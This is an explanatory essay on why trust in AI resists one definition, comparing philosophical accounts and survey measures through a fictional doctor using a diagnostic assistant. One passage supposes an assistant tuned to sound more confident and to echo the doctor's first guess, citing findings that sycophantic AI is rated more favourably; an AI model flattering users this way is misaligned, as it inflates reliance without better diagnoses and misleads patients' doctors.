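# Why trust in AI is hard to define, and why its measures do not combine into one definition

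## What people mean when they say they trust an AI

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study trust in artificial intelligence, asking when and why people depend on AI systems and whether they should. The European Commission has published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and developers hope that trust will bring them users. Yet there is no agreed definition of trust in AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes several things a person may mean by saying that they trust an AI tool. They may mean that they believe it performs well, that they think they could rely on it when the outcome is uncertain, or that they find it sincere or in some way good. Or they may mean only that they use it and let it influence what they do. All of these can be true of one person at once, and the ambiguity matters only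 when some are true and others are not.

### The doctor and the diagnostic assistant

Imagine a doctor who works with an AI assistant that proposes diagnoses based on patients' histories and test results. The doctor decides what to do with each proposal. The doctor tells colleagues that the assistant is reliable, but doubts that the company behind it puts patients first. On a questionnaire about trust in the assistant, the doctor gets a moderate score. According to the clinic's records, the doctor follows the assistant's advice nine times in ten.

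People could agree on every fact in the story and still disagree about how much the doctor trusts the AI. Those who think of trust as a belief in competence will answer "a lot", while those who think of it as a belief in good motives will answer "not much". The questionnaire supports "somewhat", and the clinic's records support "almost completely".

The doctor is fictional but plausible. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians said they use AI professionally, though mostly for documentation and summaries. Experiments have also found a gap between what clinicians report and what they do. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases,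 each with an AI recommendation, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was right. They rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). These are averages, so they don't show that anyone spotted an error and accepted it anyway. But a hospital that looked only at the ratings would have been too confident that clinicians were rejecting wrong recommendations.

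Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI described as 80% accurate. In this study, by contrast, trust scores from a questionnaire predicted how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice, but they explained only 5.8% of the variation.

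If the fictional doctor would have reached most of the same diagnoses alone, following the AI's advice nine times in ten may involve very little dependence on it. In the same data, the dermatologist's final answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong in about two thirds of the 5,352 judgements, but that figure overstates how much the dermatologists relied on the AI. In the 1,953 judgements where one had started out right and the other wrong, the dermatologist switched to the AI's side only 221 times, or about 11%.

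### Who trusts whom, and to do what

Part of the difficulty in defining trust goes away once we specify who trusts whom to do what. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) distinguish the trustor from the trustee, the party to be trusted. They add that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone specifies what for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* likewise describes trust as generally having three parts, in the form "A trusts B to do X."

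In the doctor's case, the trustor is clear, but the trustee could be the assistant or the company, and there are many possible tasks. The doctor can, without contradiction, trust the assistant to interpret a blood test and distrust the company to put patients before revenue. Trust can also vary greatly with the task. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians in which 75% trusted AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% trusted it for critically ill patients in intensive care.

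Still, this doesn't remove all the ambiguity. The company trains and updates the assistant, so doubting the company partly means doubting what the assistant will do next year. Even with one doctor, one assistant and one task, such as diagnosing routine infections, "trust" could refer to four different things.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the assistant that would justify trusting it, such as its accuracy on the kind of patient the doctor treats. The story gives no direct evidence of these properties, since the doctor could be following nine tenths of the advice of a machine that is wrong half the time.

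Perceived trustworthiness is the doctor's own judgement of those properties, and it may be mistaken. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity, and argue that each can vary independently. "Reliable" is a judgement about ability. The doubt about the company probably belongs under integrity, which they define as keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. It fits less well under benevolence, which they define as goodwill towards the trustor, because the trustor here is the doctor and the people who stand to lose are the patients.

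Trust as an attitude is the doctor's willingness to depend on the assistant when something could go wrong. It usually comes from perceived trustworthiness, but some people are generally more trusting than others, so two doctors who find the assistant equally trustworthy may not be equally willing to depend on it.

Reliance is what the doctor does. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a trustor takes a risk only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. The same level of trust could therefore lead the doctor to accept advice about sore throats but ignore it about suspected tumours. This also makes the intensive-care figures hard to interpret, because the clinicians may have trusted the AI less there, or trusted it equally and seen more risk. People also cooperate without trust. One of the paper's examples is an employee who appears to trust a colleague, but only because a powerful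 manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a doctor whose hospital demands a written justification for every rejected recommendation might follow the advice just to avoid the paperwork.

### The two most cited definitions

Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. On this view, the trustor takes a risk only when they act on that willingness.

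The definition was meant for people in organizations. It applies only to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. When the paper was published in 1995, there was no reason to consider whether an AI assistant is more like a colleague or more like the rain.

Nine years later, in *Trust in automation*, Lee and See applied the idea to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) say in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that this is now the most common definition in research on trust between humans and AI.

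The two definitions describe different states of mind, though they sound alike and researchers often cite them together. Lee and See set out a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classify trust as an attitude and "willingness to be vulnerable" as an intention, which comes one step later. Suppose the doctor expects the assistant to help with a diagnosis but is unwilling to rely on it, because the doctor alone would carry the legal blame for an error. This doctor trusts the assistant under the 2004 definition but not under the 1995 one. Everett and colleagues merge the two in their glossary, where trust is an attitude that reflects a willingness to rely on someone or something. That is a sensible working compromise, but it doesn't settle whether this doctor trusts the assistant.

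Neither definition requires goodwill or commitment from the trustee, which many philosophers say reliance must involve to count as trust. The trustee doesn't have to deserve the trust either. Lee and See treat that separately as calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. One of their examples of poor calibration is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If the crew trusted the system, their trust fits both definitions even though it was misplaced.

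### Definitions and metrics

A definition states what trust is. A metric is a procedure that produces a number, such as a questionnaire score or a rate of following advice, from which researchers infer how much trust there is. They call the thing they are trying to measure, in this case trust, the construct. A questionnaire can mismeasure trust, just as a thermometer can misread a fever. This is possible only because trust is something other than the questionnaire score.

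The choice of definition also determines which measures count. Scharowski and colleagues define trust as an attitude and conclude that a study which records only reliance has not really measured trust. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* leans toward including reliance in trust, and warns that trust may change even when confidence does not, because reliance on the AI may vary independently. Even with better records from the clinic, the two would still differ on what "nine times in ten" shows. Scharowski and colleagues would treat it as a possible effect of the doctor's trust, while by the review's reasoning it would be evidence of the trust itself.

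A single measure of trust often mixes several constructs. Choudhury and colleagues' trust score averages three answers: how much the clinician trusts the recommendation, how transparent it seems, and how likely the clinician is to act on it. In Lee and See's chain, these are an attitude, a belief and an intention. The three answers were strongly correlated, but that doesn't show that the questions measure the same thing.

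The doctor's moderate score may reflect a mixture of this kind. One questionnaire that Everett and colleagues list asks about the system's competence and also includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy". If someone averaged all the answers, the doctor could rate the assistant highly and the company poorly and get the same middling score as a colleague with lukewarm opinions of both. Mayer and colleagues anticipated some of this difficulty when they called trust itself the most problematic part of their model to measure, since a researcher has to capture a willingness to be vulnerable separately from any vulnerable act.

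### Three demands on a definition

A good definition of trust in AI should at least fit ordinary cases. Mayer and colleagues use this test to reject the idea that trust is just predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee trusts that boss with bad news. Ordinary usage also raises a difficulty for philosophers who hold that nobody can genuinely trust a machine. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ordinary speakers can be confused, so this finding doesn't refute those philosophers, but they still need to explain why people talk this way.

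A definition should also make trust measurable. A hospital choosing between two assistants needs to find out how much its doctors trust each one, and for what. Defining trust as whatever a doctor would do in all conceivable situations might be accurate, but nobody could test a doctor in all of them.

Finally, deceiving the trustor should not be a way to satisfy the definition. Suppose the company makes the assistant sound more confident, or has it agree more often with the doctor's first guess. The doctor's questionnaire score and rate of following advice might both go up while the diagnoses get no better. This worry is realistic, since Everett and colleagues cite another preprint in which people saw sycophantic AI tools as more intelligent and more moral. If a definition counts such a change as a gain in trust, deception becomes a legitimate means for a company or regulator that has made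 trust its goal.

This last demand conflicts with the first. A con works because its victims trust the con artist, so a definition that fits ordinary cases has to count that as trust. One way to resolve the conflict is to use "trust" for the attitude and apply the demand about deception only to trust that is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. A doctor who had studied every published test of the assistant could be justified in trusting it even if it was not trustworthy. Whether the doctor's trust is well-grounded depends on the assistant as well as the doctor's state of mind, so a questionnaire for doctors cannot establish it on its own.

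No single metric in the doctor's story is enough to define trust. Deception can raise both the questionnaire score and how often the doctor follows advice. Accuracy tests are harder to inflate by charming the doctor, but if no doctor is willing to open a highly accurate assistant, no doctor trusts it. Some have tried to combine metrics, including the US standards agency NIST, which drafted an equation for trust and later withdrew it. Any such attempt faces the question of how low one metric can fall before the trustor stops trusting, which Mayer and colleagues raised about their own three factors and left open. In the doctor's case, this means asking whether a good record of diagnoses can make up for doubts about the company, and if so, how good the record has to be. Can several metrics be joined into one definition that fits ordinary cases, permits measurement and gives no credit for deceiving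 the trustor?

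## Whether trust in a machine is more than reliance

The clinic's records show how often the doctor acts on the assistant's advice. Many philosophers would say that this shows only reliance, and that people can rely completely on a thing without trusting it, as they rely on a lamp to light up or a shelf to hold a vase. On this view, trust is what the philosopher Katherine Hawley calls reliance "plus some extra factor". Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the debate in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* and find no agreement on what the extra factor is, or on whether a machine could supply it. If no machine can, a hospital that tries to measure its doctors' trust in an AI is measuring either something other than trust or the doctors' mistake in treating the AI as something they can trust.

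### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual way to distinguish trust from reliance is to ask which reactions make sense when things go wrong. Someone whose friend tells their secret can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. Either reaction would be odd when a lamp fails, though its owner may feel disappointed. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

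People sometimes rely on other people without trusting them, too. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* describes a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. If she stays home, the burglary fails, but she has not betrayed the thief. Hatherley contrasts this with a chronically ill patient who, when the pain gets worse, goes back to the doctor who has managed the illness for 15 years. That patient relies on the doctor and also trusts the doctor.

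*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) treats vulnerability to betrayal as the test of trust. The test is conceptual rather than psychological, so it depends on whether feeling betrayed would be appropriate, not on whether anyone feels that way. A user who feels betrayed by a chatbot therefore doesn't prove that chatbots are appropriate objects of trust. This makes the test hard to turn into a metric, because a questionnaire could find out whether doctors would feel betrayed by an assistant that missed a tumour, but not whether that feeling would be appropriate.

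One apparent exception is what philosophers call therapeutic trust. Parents sometimes leave teenagers in charge of the house, half expecting them to abuse the privilege but hoping that the gesture will make them more responsible. McLeod concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that these parents risk disappointment more than betrayal. Hieronymi holds that they entrust the house to their children without fully trusting them, because full trust includes believing that the other person will do what they are trusted to do.

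Hieronymi also concludes that people can fully trust a particular person only for reasons that bear on that person's trustworthiness. The benefits of trust are only reasons to want it, or to act as if one had it. If the same holds for machines, a government that urges people to trust AI because the economy needs them to gives them no reason to trust any particular system.

### Goodwill, interest or commitment

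Baier thought trust was more than reliance because it meant relying on people's goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits or fear of punishment. Karen Jones added in 1996 that you expect the people you trust to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that you are counting on them. This explains betrayal well, since a friend who tells your secret turns out to care less about you than you thought.

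McLeod collects the standard objections to the goodwill theory of trust. People seem able to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well. A con artist relies on the victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. And "goodwill" leaves out many cases of trust if it means friendly feeling, but explains very little if it means any decent motive. Jones eventually gave up the theory for this reason.

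Russell Hardin argued instead that you trust people when you believe they have made your interests part of their own, typically because they want to keep their relationship with you. In a passage Hatherley quotes, Hardin says he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. McLeod's counterexample to Hardin is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them and wants them to stay. He serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. A company that keeps its diagnostic assistant accurate only so that hospitals renew their contracts raises a milder version of the same problem.

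For Hawley, trust depends on commitment, not motives. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch. You can rely on the leftovers, but you have no complaint if one day there are none, unless the two of you had planned that day's lunch together. To trust people to do something, on this account, is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. This explains why nobody distrusts a broken lamp, since lamps have no commitments.

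Commitment looks like the easiest of the three proposals to extend to machines, because it doesn't require any particular feeling or motive. Some computer scientists tie trust to a stated contract. A language model that writes "I will flag any drug interactions" has produced the words of a commitment, but that may not be enough to bind it to them.

### The argument that trusting AI is a category mistake

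The European Commission's expert group on AI applies the word "trustworthy" to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations around it. Hatherley and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, both think this is a confusion. Their arguments differ in detail but share this outline:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to count on their having the right motives, or to hold them to an obligation.
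2. Only something with motives can have the right ones, and only something that can deserve blame can have an obligation.
3. AI systems have no motives of the relevant kind and cannot deserve blame.
4. So people can rely on AI systems, but trusting them is a category mistake, a mistake about what kind of thing they are.

Ryan grants that AI meets several of the usual conditions for trust. Passengers in a self-driving car can be confident that it will get them home, it may be competent to do so, and they are vulnerable if it isn't. But Ryan argues that AI lacks the right motivation and cannot betray anyone. A trustee with goodwill has to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it, and nothing can matter to a system without feelings. Hatherley points out that if an AI misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather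 than the AI.

Some theories of trust do not require the trustee to have motives or obligations. What Ryan calls the rational account defines trust as calculating that the trustee will probably do what you expect, and AI easily meets this standard. Ryan replies that this account describes reliance, not trust. Without that reply, Ryan's argument would show only that AI fails to meet two of the three theories of trust.

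Even if the argument succeeds, people could still trust an AI, because trust is an attitude and attitudes can rest on false beliefs. On Hawley's definition, a doctor who wrongly believes that the assistant has made a commitment, and relies on it to keep that commitment, does trust the assistant. Ryan calls this misplaced trust. A questionnaire could therefore still measure how much doctors trust an AI, but their trust could never be well-grounded. For anyone who hopes to calibrate trust to trustworthiness, the right amount of trust in an AI would be zero, however accurate it was.

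Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise. People who accept "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon" would presumably resist the comparison.

Critics of trust in AI also warn about its consequences. Joanna Bryson, whom Durán and Pozzi quote, expects "malicious actors" to escape liability by blaming a system's autonomy. Hatherley worries that patients who depend on AI will lose something valuable in their relationships with doctors. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "trust", but they would apply even if it made sense to trust an AI.

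### Could an AI have motives or obligations?

Some resist the argument by saying that AI systems are agents in a weak sense. Durán and Pozzi describe several versions of this reply. Starke and colleagues start from the Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to keep the building locked, they count it as a minimal agent, and they see no reason to deny AI the same status. They assess an AI's "intentions" by its effects, so a system with discriminatory results gives people less reason to trust it. Chen argues that AI systems derive a kind of intentionality from the people who make them. Lewis and Marsh think that reserving agency and intentionality for humans is unjustified exceptionalism.

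The example of the key gives this view little support. If the key is enough of an agent to be trusted, then a lamp on a timer probably is too, and the lamp was supposed to be a clear case of something that cannot betray anyone. Durán and Pozzi doubt whether a minimal agent could be responsible or accountable in the way that trust seems to require. Jones wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial" can be trusted, but the same passage excludes machinery, and its examples of non-human agents are firms and government bodies.

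Language models are a harder case for Ryan's argument, which covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and treats any show of emotion by a machine as a programmed response. Nobody writes a language model's expressions of concern in advance, and agents built on such models can pursue a goal through many steps that no programmer specified. Ryan's description therefore doesn't fit these systems, but the central claim, that the system feels nothing and cannot answer for what it does, might still be true. Fluent expressions of concern are weak evidence against that claim, since a model trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything. Accuracy tests and records of how often doctors follow a system's advice would not help settle the question either.

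### Relying without checking

A different reply is that trust does not require the trustee to have motives or obligations. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (*In AI We Trust Incrementally*, 2019) define simple trust as being willing to rely on someone or something for a goal, and planning to do so without gathering or processing more information about whether it can do the job. They call a trustee trustworthy if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it in this way. Reflective trust is the belief that the trustee has these properties, and its strength is the probability the trustor assigns to that belief. Paradigmatic trust combines simple and reflective trust.

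Trust and reliance can each exist without the other. Two co-workers from countries that were once at war may each conclude that the other is trustworthy and still be unable to stop checking on them. Conversely, a data scientist may rely on an AI product to serve a client's business goals without having a view on whether it will do so, because judging that is not part of the job.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example that independently supports linking trust with not checking. If you say you trust someone to drive straight home but secretly follow them all the way, it is doubtful that you trust them at all. The link also suggests that the clinic could test whether the doctor trusts the assistant by recording how often the doctor looks at the scan before accepting the diagnosis. Neither the questionnaire nor the clinic's current records include this measure.

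But not checking can't be all there is to trust. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require constant monitoring. People rely on lamps without inspecting them, so by this definition they have simple trust in their lamps. Ferrario and colleagues also allow that time pressure can produce simple trust, so a doctor with four minutes per patient might count as trusting an assistant merely for lack of time to check it. Paradigmatic trust avoids this second problem, since the doctor must also believe that the assistant is trustworthy, but it still doesn't distinguish trusting a friend from relying on a lamp.

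The most serious objection, made by Nickel, Franssen and Kroes in 2010, is that rational-choice accounts can't explain why blame or a sense of betrayal is appropriate when genuine trust fails. If trusting is only predicting, a failure is just a wrong prediction, and the sensible response is to make a better one. Ryan gives a variant of the sexist employer example, in which the employer now behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they can trust him. But if he stopped behaving well, he would disappoint them rather than betray them, because they never believed he meant well.

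One answer is that there are two kinds of trust. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the trustee will deliver, from affective trust, in which the trustor also believes that the trustee ought to deliver and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed, but Faulkner regards both kinds as genuine. On this view, the objection shows that trust in a machine differs from trust in a friend, which few people would deny, but does not establish whether it counts as trust.

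Some cases are hard to classify as either trust or reliance. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but agrees that it would be unfair to call this betrayal. Ryan counts it as disappointment. Yet Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", so on a literal reading Tavani's reaction might be a sign of trust. Baier's test gives little guidance about disputed cases like this one, although it works well for lamps and friends.

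Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, instead of looking for an extra factor that separates trust from reliance. Trust rises as the trustor devotes fewer resources to monitoring, and as the trustor expects to gain more from the trustee's success. Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to read X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts its correct readings and rejects its wrong ones. But he also studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as they do, but trusts it less.

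This definition makes trust measurable, and Ferrario means it to cover language models as well as diagnostic tools. But the expected gain depends on the trustor's confidence, so a system could raise the level of trust merely by sounding more convincing. Ferrario can reply that reliance should also be appropriate and rest on the system's real capabilities, and that a persuasive but inaccurate system would fail both requirements. In that case, the protection against deception comes from those further requirements, and a high level of trust is not by itself a good sign.

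### Trust in the people behind the system

Suppose the assistant misses a tumour, and the doctor then learns that the company had hidden test results showing that the assistant often missed such tumours. The doctor could reasonably feel betrayed by the company. For reasons like this, Margit Sutrop concludes that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Her conclusion adds to Ryan's and Hatherley's arguments more than it challenges them. Ryan says much the same about eBay, whose users rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff.

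Philip Nickel's version keeps a role for the machine. A doctor who lets an AI estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery hands over some discretion to it. The doctor expects that the system will work and also that it ought to work, and this second expectation turns the reliance into trust. But the developers bear the obligation to make it work. In Durán and Pozzi's summary, the AI is only the object of that obligation, and the doctor trusts the developers "through the AI application". They wonder whether Nickel's view then differs from Sutrop's.

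They also object that developers often can't foresee what a learning system will do. On responsibility, Ryan fairly answers that a carmaker whose self-driving car crashes should not escape liability because the car made its own decision. This answer works less well for trust. If the company tested the assistant carefully and published its limits, an error nobody could have foreseen is bad luck, and the doctor has no one to feel betrayed by.

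The fictional doctor poses a different problem for Sutrop, because this doctor thinks the assistant is reliable but doubts that the company puts patients first. On Sutrop's view, the doctor has little trust in the AI, even though the doctor follows its advice nine times in ten. Some researchers prefer to account for both judgements. A model that Parashou describes treats a language model as the trustee and counts its developers' credibility as one of several influences on trust. The model can represent the doctor's mixed feelings, but it assumes that a language model is the sort of thing that people can trust.

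Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with autonomous and opaque systems in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. The handler is responsible for what happens, but the team still depends on trust. Ryan had argued that a dog that tears up the couch can disappoint its owner but not betray them. If Wood is right that people and dogs can trust each other anyway, then a trustee need not be a full moral agent. People who think trust requires goodwill could accept this and still exclude AI, because a dog may well care about its handler. Wood admits that the analogy fails in places. Wood also classes language models among the lower-impact systems for which simple guidelines can be enough, which seems right for drafting letters but not for proposing diagnoses.

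Ryan and Hatherley prefer the term "reliable AI". *Keep Trusting* defends "trustworthy AI" as a name for the ethically relevant, value-laden aspects of how people design and use these systems. Wood gives an example of what reliability might leave out. One targeting system hits enemy vehicles dependably but takes no account of civilians nearby, while another strikes less dependably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are nearby. Ryan could answer that the task should have included sparing civilians, in which case the first system is unreliable too. That answer works, but deciding what belongs in the task is a moral decision.

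### When reliance is justified

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that people can rely on AI. Durán and Pozzi compare two answers to the question of when they should. One is transparency, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's outputs when they can see how it produces them. Nobody can follow every calculation in a large neural network, so in practice transparency means partial explanations. Quantitative Input Influence, for example, is a method that measures how much each input affects the result. Its inventors applied it to a system that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The method showed that the result was driven by marital status, relationship and education rather than ethnicity or country of origin.

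An explanation of this kind usually comes from a second program, which could itself be faulty or biased. A third program used to check the second could have the same problems. Even a faithful explanation may not show that the output is correct. A doctor may learn that the assistant labelled a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, and still not know whether it is melanoma.

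The other answer, computational reliabilism, accepts that the system is a black box. People are justified in believing its outputs if it is a reliable process, which Durán and Pozzi define as one that yields scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". The evidence comes from three kinds of reliability indicator:

- **Technical performance:** accuracy and error rates, but also how well developers collected the data and chose their tests.
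- **Scientific practice:** how well the system and its data draw on established theories and findings.
- **Social scrutiny:** whether the outputs survive debate, replication and independent testing. When the firm BenevolentAI used its system to identify the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it raised the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious with those patients.

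"More often than not" is a low standard for medicine, where a machine that was right 51% of the time could be dangerous. Durán and Pozzi raise the related worry that a system can remain reliable overall after telling a cancer patient that nothing is wrong. They also describe a "tyranny of the few". Researchers rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can dominate the verdict, and nobody knows how many would be enough. In practice, these few are likely to be accuracy scores, because researchers can measure accuracy on a test set in minutes, while scientific debate can take years.

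Their best example of a gap between reliance and trust may only show a lack of reliability. A neural network reportedly sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with 95% accuracy, and they say that it is reliable but that a judge could not trust it. But it looks reliable only if accuracy is the sole indicator. No accepted theory connects the shape of a mouth with guilt, so the network does badly on another indicator, scientific practice, and no extra factor is needed to explain why a judge should ignore it.

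The two answers may be compatible. Ferrario and Loi (2022) ask whether explanation methods could count as reliability indicators. If they can, an explanation would be one more piece of evidence alongside accuracy and scientific scrutiny, and its incompleteness would matter less.

### Which metrics each account allows

Few of these philosophers propose metrics, but their definitions imply what could count as evidence that the doctor trusts the assistant. The middle column omits accuracy tests because they are evidence about the assistant rather than the doctor.

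| Account | Evidence that the doctor trusts the assistant | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | Answers showing that the doctor counts on the assistant's goodwill | Rate of following advice |
| Shared interest (Hardin) | Answers showing that the doctor thinks the assistant has made the doctor's interests its own | Belief that the assistant is accurate |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Belief that the assistant has a commitment, plus reliance on it to meet that commitment | Either one without the other |
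| Category mistake (Ryan, Hatherley) | Questionnaire answers, but only as evidence of misplaced trust | Rate of following advice, which shows reliance |
| Minimal agency (Starke and colleagues) | Ratings of the assistant's reliability, competence and "intentions" | Ratings of competence alone |
| Simple trust (Ferrario and colleagues) | Willingness to rely on the assistant, with no plan to check it further | A high trust score from a doctor who keeps checking |
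| Paradigmatic trust (Ferrario and colleagues) | The same, plus the doctor's stated confidence that the assistant is trustworthy | Not checking because there is no time |
| Trust as a degree of reliance (Ferrario) | Time and effort spent on checking, together with the gain the doctor expects | Rate of following advice |
| Discretionary authority (Nickel) | Which decisions the doctor hands over, plus the belief that the system ought to perform well | A prediction that it will perform well |
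| Trust in people (Sutrop) | Answers about the developers, the company and the hospital | Any measure of the doctor's reliance on the assistant |

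## Trust as an attitude, measured by questionnaires

If trust is an attitude, the obvious way to find out whether doctors trust an assistant is to ask them, and most researchers do. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology. The scales' designers disagree about what to ask and how many attitudes the answers reveal.

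### How answers become a score

Suppose a hospital asks its doctors to rate four statements, called items, about a diagnostic assistant from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"): it is accurate, rarely fails, puts patients first, and is honest about its limits. The hospital can average all four answers into one score, or average the first two and the last two separately to get two subscale scores. If it adds a negative item such as "The assistant is deceptive", it has to reverse the answers to that item before averaging by subtracting them from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6.

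Researchers then check whether people answer the items consistently, which they call reliability. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 when doctors who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. Values above 0.8 count as good. The hospital could easily get such a value by asking whether the assistant is accurate, correct and right, because the three questions mean nearly the same thing. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a scale covers everything that matters about trust. It also doesn't show that the items all measure one thing.

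Researchers can investigate that last point with factor analysis. Suppose doctors who call the assistant accurate nearly always say that it rarely fails, but these answers barely predict whether they think it puts patients first. Two underlying quantities, or factors, would then explain the answers better than one. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the correlations between answers to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide in advance how many factors there are and which questions belong to each, then calculate how well that model reproduces the correlations. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, a measure of error that should be below 0.06.

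The hardest thing to establish is validity, meaning that the score measures trust, and researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for it. The hospital's score should fall after doctors watch the assistant make obvious mistakes, correlate with related attitudes such as a general readiness to trust machines, and predict whether doctors intend to use the assistant. But a measure of general enthusiasm for the assistant might also pass all three tests.

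### A scale made from words

The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most often predates modern chatbots. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published a journal version in 2000. They wanted to base it on how people understand trust rather than on a theory, so they started with vocabulary.

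Seven students of linguistics or English helped the researchers draw up a list of 96 words connected with trust. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people each rated the similarity of every possible pair of 30 of the words, a total of 435 pairs. The researchers used these ratings to sort the words into 12 groups and wrote one statement for each group. "Honor" and "integrity" became "The system has integrity". "The system is reliable" represents a group that included "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love".

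The finished scale has seven favourable items, including "I can trust the system", and five unfavourable ones, such as "The system is deceptive". It mixes judgements of performance and character because people find the words for them similar. No one rated an actual system in any of the three studies, and Jian and colleagues said that the scale still needed validation. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, later found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings.

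Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because a word's average rating for trust had a correlation of about −0.95 with its average rating for distrust. But this correlation is across words, not people. It shows that words like "honesty" and "cheat" have opposite connotations, which leaves open whether one person could both trust and distrust the same machine.

### Is distrust the low end of trust?

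Scharowski and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, which first appeared in 2024. They showed 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

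As expected, the good chatbot scored higher on the seven trust items, averaging 4.57 against 2.00 for the bad one. But a single factor fitted the answers poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for the trust and distrust items fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), though the RMSEA was still well above the usual limit. Trust and distrust scores correlated strongly, at −0.70, but some people could still score high or low on both. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, in two studies with 270 people each.

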